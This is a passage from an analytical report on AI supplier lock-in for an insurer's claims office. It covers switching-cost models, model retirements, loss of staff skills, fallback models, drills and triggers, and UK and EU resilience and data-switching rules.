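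With a 10% chance of having to leave, the office would stop adding integrations based on expected value before it reached the limit. With a 5% chance, expected value would justify 51 integrations, with an exit cost of 178.5 units, but the limit would hold the office to 26. The office would give up about 1.5 units of expected benefit to keep an exit it could still afford.

We assume that switching costs grow with every pair of integrations, which an office can check by counting the pairs of its systems that exchange data or depend on each other's output. If each integration interacted with only four others, moving *n* of them would cost 1.2*n*. Moving forty would cost 48 units instead of 118, and an office following the expected-value calculation would never stop adding integrations, though the 51st would still push the switching cost above the limit of 60.

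Connections to other organisations can also add to switching costs. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it. A claims office whose agents exchange files with repair firms and hospitals may likewise depend on those organisations when it changes supplier.

### What a shared gateway changes

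A *gateway*, also called an abstraction layer, is software that sits between an institution's systems and the AI models. The systems send their requests to the gateway in one format, and it translates them for whichever model the institution uses. If the institution changes supplier, staff can update the gateway instead of the connection in every system.

Suppose altering the gateway costs 5 units, and checking each integration's prompts and answers afterwards costs 0.5. If the gateway removes all the pairwise work, the cost of moving becomes

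5 + 0.5*n*

A gateway may remove less than that. It can standardise the format of a request, but the payment system may still depend on how the current model words the results of a fraud check. The last column below assumes half of the pairwise cost remains.

| Integrations | No gateway | Gateway removes all pairwise cost | Gateway removes half |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 14.5 | 10 | 12.25 |
| 21 | 42 | 15.5 | 26 |
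| 40 | 118 | 25 | 64 |

If the gateway removes all the pairwise cost, it lowers the total switching cost from the seventh integration onwards. If it removes only half, the total still grows faster than the number of integrations and exceeds the limit of 60 at the 39th.

These figures leave out the cost of building and running the gateway. A gateway failure could also stop every integration at once. If the AI supplier provides the gateway, leaving that supplier means replacing the gateway too.

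### What happens when suppliers retire models

Suppliers regularly withdraw old models, which forces their customers to switch models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications responded to retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim searched GitHub and found 22,555 relevant code changes from 2024 to 2026, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates for the errors.

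An estimated 82% of migrations came after the supplier had shut the model down, with a median delay of 39 days. Not all of these applications had broken. Two reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations they checked as repairs to a working service and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage. Most of the rest were updates to lists of models.

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of migrations were late. Only 13% were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants, which had a year's notice. Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 60% to 65%. But notice can't be the only factor, since 97% of the matched changes for one OpenAI model came late despite six months' notice. Developers had to rewrite code to leave the Assistants API, which may have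 encouraged them to plan.

In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application had returned an apology, an empty result or some other substitute instead of showing an error. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A claims office with a similar fault could keep sending out decisions after its model had stopped working.

Most fixes were small, with a median of 14 lines added and 6 deleted. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. The work was much greater for more complex applications:

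| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Developers *fine-tune* a model by training it further for their own task, and they lose that training when the supplier retires the original model. These figures show that one integration can cost far more than another, but they don't measure whether costs grow with each pair.

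Gateways made little difference to timing. In applications that already had one, 70% of migrations were late, compared with 72% in those without. Kim concludes that a gateway still reduces the size of the fix, but the study's medians were higher with a gateway (20 added lines in 4 files) than without one (8 lines in 2 files). Applications with gateways may have been larger to begin with, and they accounted for only 115 migrations, so the comparison cannot show whether a gateway saves work.

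Experience did not make developers more likely to migrate on time either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both in the first retirement and in later ones, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

Moving off a retired model is easier than moving off one with a serious fault, because the supplier announces the retirement date and often recommends a successor. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model moved to a different supplier, so most provide little evidence about the cost of changing suppliers. Kim also could not observe projects that moved without naming the old model or never moved. An insurer would probably watch its systems more closely than many open-source developers do, but the claims office should not assume that an easy fix will happen on time.

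Companies with paying customers face more work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration at Verint, which sells customer service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The supplier was retiring the system's model, Claude 3 Haiku, and Verint has had to change models roughly every 12 months.

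Eleven models passed Verint's checks on cost, privacy, licensing and similar matters. Two of them could not reliably produce the required output format. Verint rejected three more because it could not be confident that they answered as well as the old model, and another because it was too slow. Of the remaining five, the most accurate was expensive and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions compared. Verint chose a cheaper model that was available everywhere, but it could not process files, so the company needed a second new model for that work.

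Testing was also difficult. Verint used AI to grade the answers, and even its best automated grader accepted an estimated 38% of wrong answers to questions about the company's own type of documents. Three people had to grade a sample by hand so that Verint could correct for the grader's mistakes.

Casey and colleagues tried adapting the prompt to one of the new models by hand and with software, but none of the new versions was clearly better across their tests. For Verint, the supplier-specific instructions mattered less than the output format, the testing and where each model was available. The new models matched or improved on the old system's quality at a lower cost, so a forced migration can leave an institution better off if it has time to compare the alternatives.

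### What it costs to move a long history

A long case file can also make changing suppliers expensive. Many AI suppliers keep a *cache* of text they have already processed and charge less when the customer sends the same text again. A new supplier has no cache of the file, so it charges full price at first.

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared two suppliers. They sent the same history to the current supplier, which had it cached, and to a new supplier, which did not. They did this 20 times for each of three lengths, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). They also sent the history to the current supplier without a cache.

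| Length of history | Extra cost compared with the current supplier's cached price | Cost compared with the current supplier's uncached price |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% | 46.8% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% | 44.3% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% | 44.2% lower |

Switching therefore cost about 12 to 25 times more than staying with a supplier that had the history in its cache, but less than sending the same history uncached to the current supplier. Lu and colleagues conclude that the premium reflects the value of the cache, not a penalty imposed by the new supplier. The current supplier would lose this price advantage if it lost its cache.

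The percentages are large because the cached price is so low. The new supplier's list price was about 11 US cents per million tokens, and the supplier split the same text into up to 40% more tokens than the current one did, so sending a history of 200,000 tokens would cost about 3 cents. If the claims office had 50,000 open claims of that length, moving them all would cost about $1,600. Even at 100 times the price, the total would be about $160,000, which is small compared with a loss of 20 million.

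The delay might matter more. With a history of 200,000 tokens and no cache, the current supplier began to answer in about 4 seconds and the new one in about 71. The new supplier took 41 seconds even with a cache, so most of this delay came from its own service rather than the missing cache. The experiment covered only two suppliers, and other pairs could give very different results.

### Finding a model before replacing it

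An institution may not know everywhere it uses a model. The House report warns that companies can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and include it in other products without disclosing where it came from. The claims office could therefore stop using a supplier and still have that supplier's model inside its document scanner or fraud software.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the House chairmen's warning that removing Chinese open-weight models, if they become established, could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen base this on earlier network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Years after the first official warning, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The foreword gives a shorter estimate for products built on AI models: replacing them "can take months of work".

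The longer estimate is therefore based on an analogy with hardware. Replacing a model doesn't require physical work on a mast, but models are harder to find than masts. The chairmen also want to restrict Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Their proposal for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, would be useful whatever country a model came from, because without one an institution cannot know how many integrations it would have to move.

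### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

AI may also reduce switching costs. Sobrado (2026) argues in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* that AI now does the tedious work of migration, so customers can negotiate harder with their suppliers. This is plausible for rewriting code, converting data and drafting tests. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* uses this example to show that a large enough price difference can overcome switching costs.

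Kim's results suggest that making coding easier would solve only part of the problem. Developers usually had to change very few lines, and they credited an AI coding assistant in 43% of the matched changes, yet most migrations were still late. Many were probably late because nobody noticed the deadline or gave it priority. Kim recommends software that checks the models an application uses against suppliers' retirement dates and gives advance warning. Even with AI's help, someone still has to approve permissions, sign contracts and check whether the new system's decisions are right.

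A firm that uses several models can still be locked in, because one model may not be able to replace another. DoorDash, the food delivery company, sends simpler code reviews to Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Claude Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. If Fable 5 became unavailable, Kimi might not be good enough for the harder reviews. This weakens another argument against lock-in, that many firms already use several models. A chart in Messer's article shows the share of enterprises using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%, though Messer is an entrepreneur with a business interest in the subject.

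DoorDash does have some advantages over a firm with a single model. It already has software that directs work to different models and its own tests for comparing them. The claims office would gain similar advantages by regularly sending some claims to its second supplier, as long as it sent the difficult ones too, and enough claims overall to show that the supplier could take over.

Lower migration costs could make it harder for an institution to switch. Suppose AI halves every cost in the model of integrations without a gateway. Leaving with 21 integrations would then cost 21 units instead of 42. But the office would have a reason to keep adding integrations up to the 51st, when leaving would cost about 89 units, well over its limit of 60. An office that followed expected value would still consider itself better off, because its expected net benefit would rise from 2.1 to about 6.4 units.

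If the office kept to the limit, it would stop at 40 integrations and could still leave. Its expected net benefit would be 6.1 units, only about 0.3 below the maximum.

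## Whether the exit works when it is needed

An office that stops at 40 integrations could leave its supplier, but it may not manage to when it needs to. B's recovery score of 95% holds only if people who have hardly settled a claim in years still know how, and if someone orders the switch in time.

### If B's exit works half the time

Suppose B's exit works only half the time the office needs it. A fault still costs 20 million when the exit works, but it costs 120 million when the exit fails, because the office also loses the 100 million that the exit would have saved. The average payoff after a fault falls from −20 million to −70 million.

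| Architecture | Sound | Fault, exit works | Fault, exit fails | Expected value at a 10% chance of a fault | Maximum regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | +50 | −150 | −150 | 30 | 150 |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | +35 | −20 | −120 | 24.5 | 120 |
| C. AI advises only | +15 | −5 | −5 | 13 | 35 |
| D. No adoption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

None of the rules now selects B. Expected value selects A, minimax regret selects C and maximin selects D. The recoverability constraint selects C, because B's score of 50% is below the required 90% and its worst loss is almost five times the limit of 25 million. B has the highest expected value only if the probability of a fault is between about 16% and 24%, compared with 10% to 57% when the exit was reliable.

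The office should count a failed exit in the recovery score, not as a separate failure on its list. No exit is certain to work, so a separate entry would disqualify every architecture that depends on one. However, a fault has a 10% chance of occurring, so an exit that just reaches 90% reliability still leaves the office with a 1% chance of losing 120 million.

Raising the exit's reliability from 50% to 90% would increase B's expected value to 28.5 million and let B pass the test. An office following the constraint could then choose B instead of C, so it should be willing to pay up to 15.5 million for the improvement. An office that maximizes expected value would pay nothing, because A would still be worth more.

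### Skills after a few months of AI

The best-known evidence on whether people can still work without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

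The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

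Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, as one would expect if that rate had been unusually high by chance.

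The doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI switched on (in 25.3% of examinations) than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had become less careful even with the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

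| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, although the two studies used different measures. The result for the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations after giving up AI, and the well over a year's practice the group had gained in the meantime could have hidden a loss of skill.

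Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have paid less attention when it was off. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit had time to fade. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

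If the doctors' decline is mostly a lapse of attention, the claims office could probably recover from a similar one within its 90-day limit. But the doctors in these studies never stopped performing colonoscopies, so they resemble the staff under C, who settle every claim with advice from AI. Keeping C's loss to 5 million therefore depends on staff noticing when the advice is wrong. Under B, the agents settle the claims, and staff may go for years without practice.

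People who join after the agents arrive may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial in which Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill an office would need most after a fault.

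### A fallback unused for seven years

The closest evidence on long disuse involves older software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an accounting and IT firm with almost 1,000 employees. The firm had automated its clients' fixed-asset accounting, which tracks, for accounts and tax, how buildings, machines and other assets lose value. In 2015 it dropped the software to simplify its systems, and the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets.

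They had forgotten much of it, and some had never learned it. They also couldn't specify what the replacement system needed to do, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. One accountant recalled that the firm left out a feature that seemed like a luxury but turned out to allocate differences between two sets of depreciation figures. Nobody made those allocations for two years.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same firm, found that the errors were discovered when clients and the tax agency asked about figures that did not match. By then the firm had used the software for seven years. It had assigned one employee to keep the others' knowledge up to date, but that person disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

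The firm hired consultants from the old software's supplier to correct the accounts. The accountants worked out the software's methods from its old records, attended compulsory training and wrote manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. The firm regained control of its work, but the expert who had left did not return.

The accounting firm's exit would have exceeded a claims office's 90-day limit many times over, even though the firm chose when to leave. The firm could also still open the old software and pay its supplier for help. An office leaving a faulty or withdrawn AI system might be unable to do either.

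The case covers one firm, and only three of the employees interviewed for the 2018 paper had worked with both systems, so it can't show how often such fallbacks fail. It does show that documentation is a poor substitute for practice. The old software could explain its calculations, and its supplier offered training, but the accountants rarely used the explanations, and one remembered tuning out during internal training because the software already handled everything.

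### When someone else orders the exit

An institution may have to leave a supplier whose model works well. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded in person that Anthropic accept all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, because its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion.

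Those 180 days ended on 2 September. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude. This suggests the removal had overrun the deadline, although the litigation may have contributed to the delay.

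Other federal agencies received an order to cut ties with Anthropic, but a judge in California struck it down in August, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). An agency that had already removed Claude was then free to bring it back, but could have done so quickly only if it had kept its prompts, tests and connections. An institution ordered to drop a model should therefore archive what it would need to restore it.

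In June, Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic introduced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. But a customer whose agents ran on Fable 5 needed a replacement immediately and would have had no time to qualify a second supplier.

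The claims office should put both an order to leave within 180 days and a sudden suspension on its list of failures. It would have time to compare replacements after the order, but it would need to have one ready before a suspension.

### A downloaded model as the fallback

An office can protect itself against a sudden suspension by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, the drop in quality need not be large.

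A fallback only has to be acceptable. If the office was satisfied three months ago with agents running on the best closed model of the time, it could probably manage for 90 days with a model of similar quality. But benchmarks don't measure how well a model settles this office's claims, so staff would have to adapt the prompts and test the results beforehand. They would also have to replace the copy from time to time, because if the gap stayed at three months, a copy downloaded today would be about 15 months behind after a year.

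The office also needs hardware that can run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, which is more than any ordinary office computer has. Renting the hardware from a cloud company would replace one dependence with another, unless the contract guaranteed capacity during an emergency.

| Failure | Downloaded model | Trained staff and the old process |
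|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws its model | Works, if tested and with hardware ready | Work, if there are enough staff |
| A government bans the supplier | Works, unless the ban also covers the downloaded model | Work |
| Both models make the same error | Does not help | Work, if staff decide without seeing the AI's answer |
| The office's own data are wrong | Does not help | May help, if staff check the original documents |
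| Claims surge after a storm | Works, if there is enough hardware | Fall behind without extra people |

The fallback could realistically be banned, since the House chairmen want to restrict Chinese models. An office that works on federal contracts might have to use an American model even if a Chinese one performed better.

Shared errors are a greater problem. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 2% of the office's 50,000 claims a year, or 1,000 claims. If the errors were independent, both models would wrongly refuse only about 20 of the same claims. If half of the first model's errors were shared, both would wrongly refuse the same 500. Switching would correct only half of the original mistakes, and the second model would add 500 of its own. Comparing the two models' answers would not reveal the shared errors, because the models would agree on them.

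The office can estimate how much the two models' errors overlap before it relies on the second model. It could give both models a set of old claims that experienced staff have decided carefully, and count the claims that both get wrong. If the overlap is large, a downloaded model protects the office against losing its supplier, but the office needs people to protect it against the hidden fault in the worked case.

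### Drills and parallel running

In a timed drill, the office withdraws the agents from part of the work without warning the staff who will take over. The clock starts with the alarm and stops when decisions meet the normal standard and the backlog is no longer growing. Someone records what went wrong, such as an expired password or a manager who could not be reached.

A drill on a few claims can test whether people know the process, but not whether enough of them know it to handle the full volume. At 50,000 claims a year, the office receives about 200 each working day. If the remaining staff can settle 120 a day, the backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches about 5,000 within the 90-day limit. The office should run at least one drill at full volume for a whole type of claim.

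The accounting firm's missing allocations would not have shown up in a one-day drill, because they affected only later balance sheets. Some drills should therefore include monthly or yearly tasks, such as reports to regulators. Staff could list everything they think the agents do before the drill, then compare the list with the system's logs afterwards.

Even a few drills can expose a bad exit. An exit that works only half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding in five drills in a row. Showing that an exit works at least 90% of the time takes many more drills (29, as given earlier).

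Parallel running provides evidence, between drills, of whether the exit would work. Staff settle a random sample of claims without seeing the agents' decisions, and a senior colleague reviews both sets of decisions. This keeps people in practice and can reveal errors that two models share. The second supplier's model can process the same sample.

The sample has to be large enough to show a decline. Suppose staff normally decide 5% of claims wrongly, and after a year with little practice they get 8% wrong. The office has about a 78% chance of finding a statistically significant increase if it samples 1,000 claims a year, but only about a 23% chance if it samples 200. At five claims a day, settling 1,000 would take one person most of a year, so the office should divide them among everyone who would have to take over.

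### A trigger set in advance

Drills show that the office can withdraw the agents, but it also needs to decide when it will. The trigger could be the share of refusals that reviewers overturn, as suggested earlier, but the office still has to choose the threshold. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the agents' refusals each month and normally overturn 10 of them (5%). The office could decide to withdraw the agents in any month when reviewers overturn 20 or more.

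| True share of refusals that are wrong | Chance of reaching the trigger in any month |
|---:|---:|
| 5% (normal) | 0.3% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 12% | 84% |

Over three years with no fault, the office would have about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm. A jump to 12% would probably set off the trigger in the first month. A rise to 8% could go on for several months without setting it off, so the office might add a second trigger based on the total over half a year.

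A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms, and after several of these, staff may start to ignore alarms. How low the office can set it depends on how easy the exit is to use. If staff can take over refusals for a week without much disruption, a false alarm does little harm and serves as a drill.

### Why institutions leave too late

B passes the recoverability test by a small margin. Its loss is 20 million and the limit is 25 million. If each day of delay after the trigger adds 0.5 million, the loss reaches the limit after 10 days. Five managers who approve the switch one after another, taking two days each, would use up the margin even if none of them objected.

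Money already spent can cause further delay. Suppose the office has spent 12 million fitting the agents to its work. It can't recover that money by staying or by leaving, so only future costs and benefits should affect the decision. But a manager who recommends leaving has to report the 12 million as a loss now, and can put that off by asking for another month to fix the problem.

Responsibility for the exit is often divided. The complaints team may notice the wrongful refusals, while the IT department controls the agents and the legal department knows what the supplier's contract permits. Each may reasonably wait for another to act. At the accounting firm, senior managers dropped the software without realising how much the accountants relied on it, and the accountants' requests for a replacement had little effect.

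Formal authority does not solve this if the people who hold it lack the knowledge needed. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. Those in charge can also contradict one another. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a week after the California ruling, the Commerce Secretary suggested that Anthropic and President Trump were "in tune", while a Pentagon official said the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

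The claims office could make withdrawal the default, so that when the trigger is reached, the duty manager withdraws the agents that day and anyone who wants to keep them running has to persuade the board. The duty manager needs written authority and technical access to do this, and a deputy to cover holidays. A drill on a Sunday evening would test whether all three are in place.

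## Laws and supervisors that already require recoverable failure

UK banks and insurers already have to plan for failure in much the way the claims office does. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises them, sets out what it expects in *Operational resilience* (2021). The rules took effect on 31 March 2022 and gave firms until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could keep their most important services within set limits during a serious disruption.

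### How the UK test works

A firm first lists its *important business services*. These are services it provides to identifiable outside users, and disrupting them could threaten the firm's safety and soundness or, for some firms, the financial stability of the UK. Insurers must also include services whose disruption could leave policyholders without adequate protection. Payroll doesn't belong on the list, but the firm has to include it in its tests if an important service depends on it.

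For each service, the firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include another measure, such as the number of interrupted transactions. To find the limit, the firm can imagine the service being unavailable for a day, then for longer, until any further disruption would threaten the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. The tolerance also applies at peak times, which for a claims office could be the weeks after a storm.

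The firm then tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen, and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the tolerance. It also does not want them to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents during the tests. A firm still has to judge which scenarios are plausible, but a rough threshold is enough.

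A service fails the test if a severe but plausible scenario would disrupt it beyond its tolerance. The firm must then plan how to fix the weakness, and by when. The supervisor is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse, but it accepts that rapid technological change may mean a firm needs more time. Firms that adopted AI in a hurry could try to rely on that allowance. A board may also accept failure in a particular scenario if it can explain why to the supervisor, so the test is less absolute than the recoverability constraint. Firms are expected to tell the regulators if they fail to meet a tolerance, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*.

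The test isn't specific to AI, but it covers AI models supplied as a service. A firm has to stay within its tolerances even if it uses outside suppliers, and it remains responsible if a supplier fails. A service that keeps running without sufficient integrity is also outside the tolerance, so a silent fault like the one in Shelby's credit-scoring example would breach it. The supervisor recognises that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it when the firm can't trust the underlying data.

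### The four architectures under the UK test

Suppose the claims office belongs to a UK insurer. Its important business service is deciding claims correctly, and it sets an impact tolerance of 30 days. If a service without integrity counts as disrupted, the 30 days for a hidden fault start when the decisions go wrong, even if no one notices until later. The table gives invented figures for the number of days before the office would again be deciding claims correctly and on time.

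| Architecture | Supplier suspends the model | Hidden fault | Epidemic keeps half the staff at home |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | 400 | 765 | 0 |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | 20 | 385 | 0 |
| C. AI advises only | 5 | 25 | 90 |
| D. No adoption | 0 | 0 | 120 |

Every architecture exceeds 30 days in at least one scenario. A takes 400 days to rebuild its old process, and the hidden fault adds the year it goes undiscovered. B can switch in 20 days, but the hidden fault adds the same year. C and D fail in the epidemic because people settle every claim. D gets no special treatment because the test is whether the service would continue, not whether the AI would.

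The office would then have to fix whichever architecture it wanted to use. If weekly audits caught the fault within 7 days, B would recover in 27 days and pass all three scenarios. Monthly audits could take 30 days to catch it, so B could need 50 days to recover and would fail. A would fail however often the office audited it, because it needs 400 days to recover even if staff notice the fault at once. C and D could pass if the office arranged for outside staff during an epidemic.

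These results would be the same if the probability of a fault were one in 1,000 instead of 10%. After repairing the architectures, the office could choose among them by expected value. B's is 16.5 million higher than C's before the cost of the repairs. The office would still need its own limit on losses, because it could restore its service within 30 days but owe more compensation than it can afford.

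### Exit strategies under EU financial rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. The provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8* requires firms to have a strategy for leaving the supplier of any information and communications technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy has to allow for the supplier failing, the quality of the service deteriorating, and the contract ending.

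The grounds for ending a contract include evidence of weaknesses in how the supplier manages its own ICT risks (Springlex, 2022) and arrangements that prevent a supervisor from effectively supervising the firm. An insurer might therefore have to leave an AI supplier whose model still works well.

According to the summary in Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a firm must leave a supplier without disrupting its business, limiting its regulatory compliance, or harming the continuity and quality of its services. Read literally, this is stricter than the UK test, because B's 20-day switch would itself be a disruption. B could avoid that disruption in a planned exit by running both suppliers side by side, but not if the first supplier suspended its model overnight.

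Whether DORA covers a hosted AI model depends on two definitions, which Springlex also reproduces. ICT services are digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, which describes a model the office reaches over the internet. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. Agents that settle every claim would clearly support such a function, but a model that drafts the staff newsletter would not.

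The exit duty can also begin to apply to a use of AI even if the software doesn't change. It might apply to Shelby's customer-service assistant, for example, if the firm cut its contact centre too far. The duty probably doesn't cover a model that the office downloads and runs on its own computers, since no supplier is providing an ongoing service, but it could apply if the office rents the hardware to run the model.

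### The right to switch under the Data Act

The EU Data Act gives customers in every sector a right to leave their supplier of "data processing services". It has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, includes computing infrastructure, software platforms and finished software that customers use on demand over a network. Most hosted AI models probably count, because their customers share a pool of the supplier's computing resources on those terms.

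The Act does not list the parts of an AI deployment, but its general definitions apply to the claims office roughly as follows.

| What the office has with its supplier | Can the office take it? |
|---|---|
| Claims it submitted, the model's answers and the related metadata | Yes |
| Prompts and training examples that staff wrote | Yes, as the office's own input |
| Settings and access permissions | Yes, if its right to use them doesn't depend on the contract |
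| A model fine-tuned on its claims | Unclear, because the supplier may claim it as intellectual property |
| The supplier's underlying model | No, if intellectual property or trade secret law protects it |

A contract can require up to two months' notice, and the supplier then normally has at most 30 days to complete the switch, which together use up the office's whole 90-day recovery limit. If the supplier can justify why 30 days is not technically feasible, the switch can take up to seven months, or about nine including the notice. The office may stop using a faulty model at once, but it should export its data regularly rather than wait until a failure to request it.

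The Act also does little to make a replacement model behave like the old one. Only suppliers of basic infrastructure must help customers achieve *functional equivalence*, meaning a materially comparable result from the same input. Suppliers of platforms and software must offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format. So a claims office would still have to adapt its prompts and test the new model's decisions.

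From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for the switching process, including transferring the data out. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists costs that will remain: penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, paying engineers to reconnect and test applications, and paying both suppliers during the transition. Suppliers can also still charge customers who use two services permanently for data transfers, but only up to the supplier's own costs. This applies to B if it regularly sends claims to its second supplier.

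Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on charges and from some of the technical duties, unless the supplier also sells them widely. An office that orders a custom claims agent may therefore have weaker rights than one that buys a standard product. Suppliers must disclose which services are highly complex or costly to leave, so the office can compare them before signing.

### Proposed changes to the EU rules

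The switching rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It includes exemptions from the switching rules for smaller suppliers and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a more flexible regime for custom-made services other than infrastructure. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants to remove all platforms and software from the switching duties, which would probably exempt most hosted AI models.

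The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would amend both DORA and the Data Act. The member states settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). EU leaders have asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. The existing switching rules apply until the changes become law.

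### A similar demand in education

Education ministers have called for some of the same protections. At a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September 2026, they adopted a statement on AI in education with eight priorities. China Education Daily's *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026) lists them. The ministers want portable data, systems that outsiders can audit, and the ability to stop using a system when necessary. They also want to work out the cost of leaving a system before adopting it. 穆 puts the number of countries at 23, while Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) reports 25.

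In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) warns that universities face a similar build-up of switching costs. UNSW Sydney is providing ChatGPT Edu to more than 80,000 students and staff, but is also developing an environment where they can use several models.

A ministerial statement is not law, and it gives universities no equivalent of an impact tolerance. A university could set its own. For example, if it has four weeks to mark exams before students graduate, it could test whether staff would finish in time without the AI.

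### Why one firm's exit concerns others

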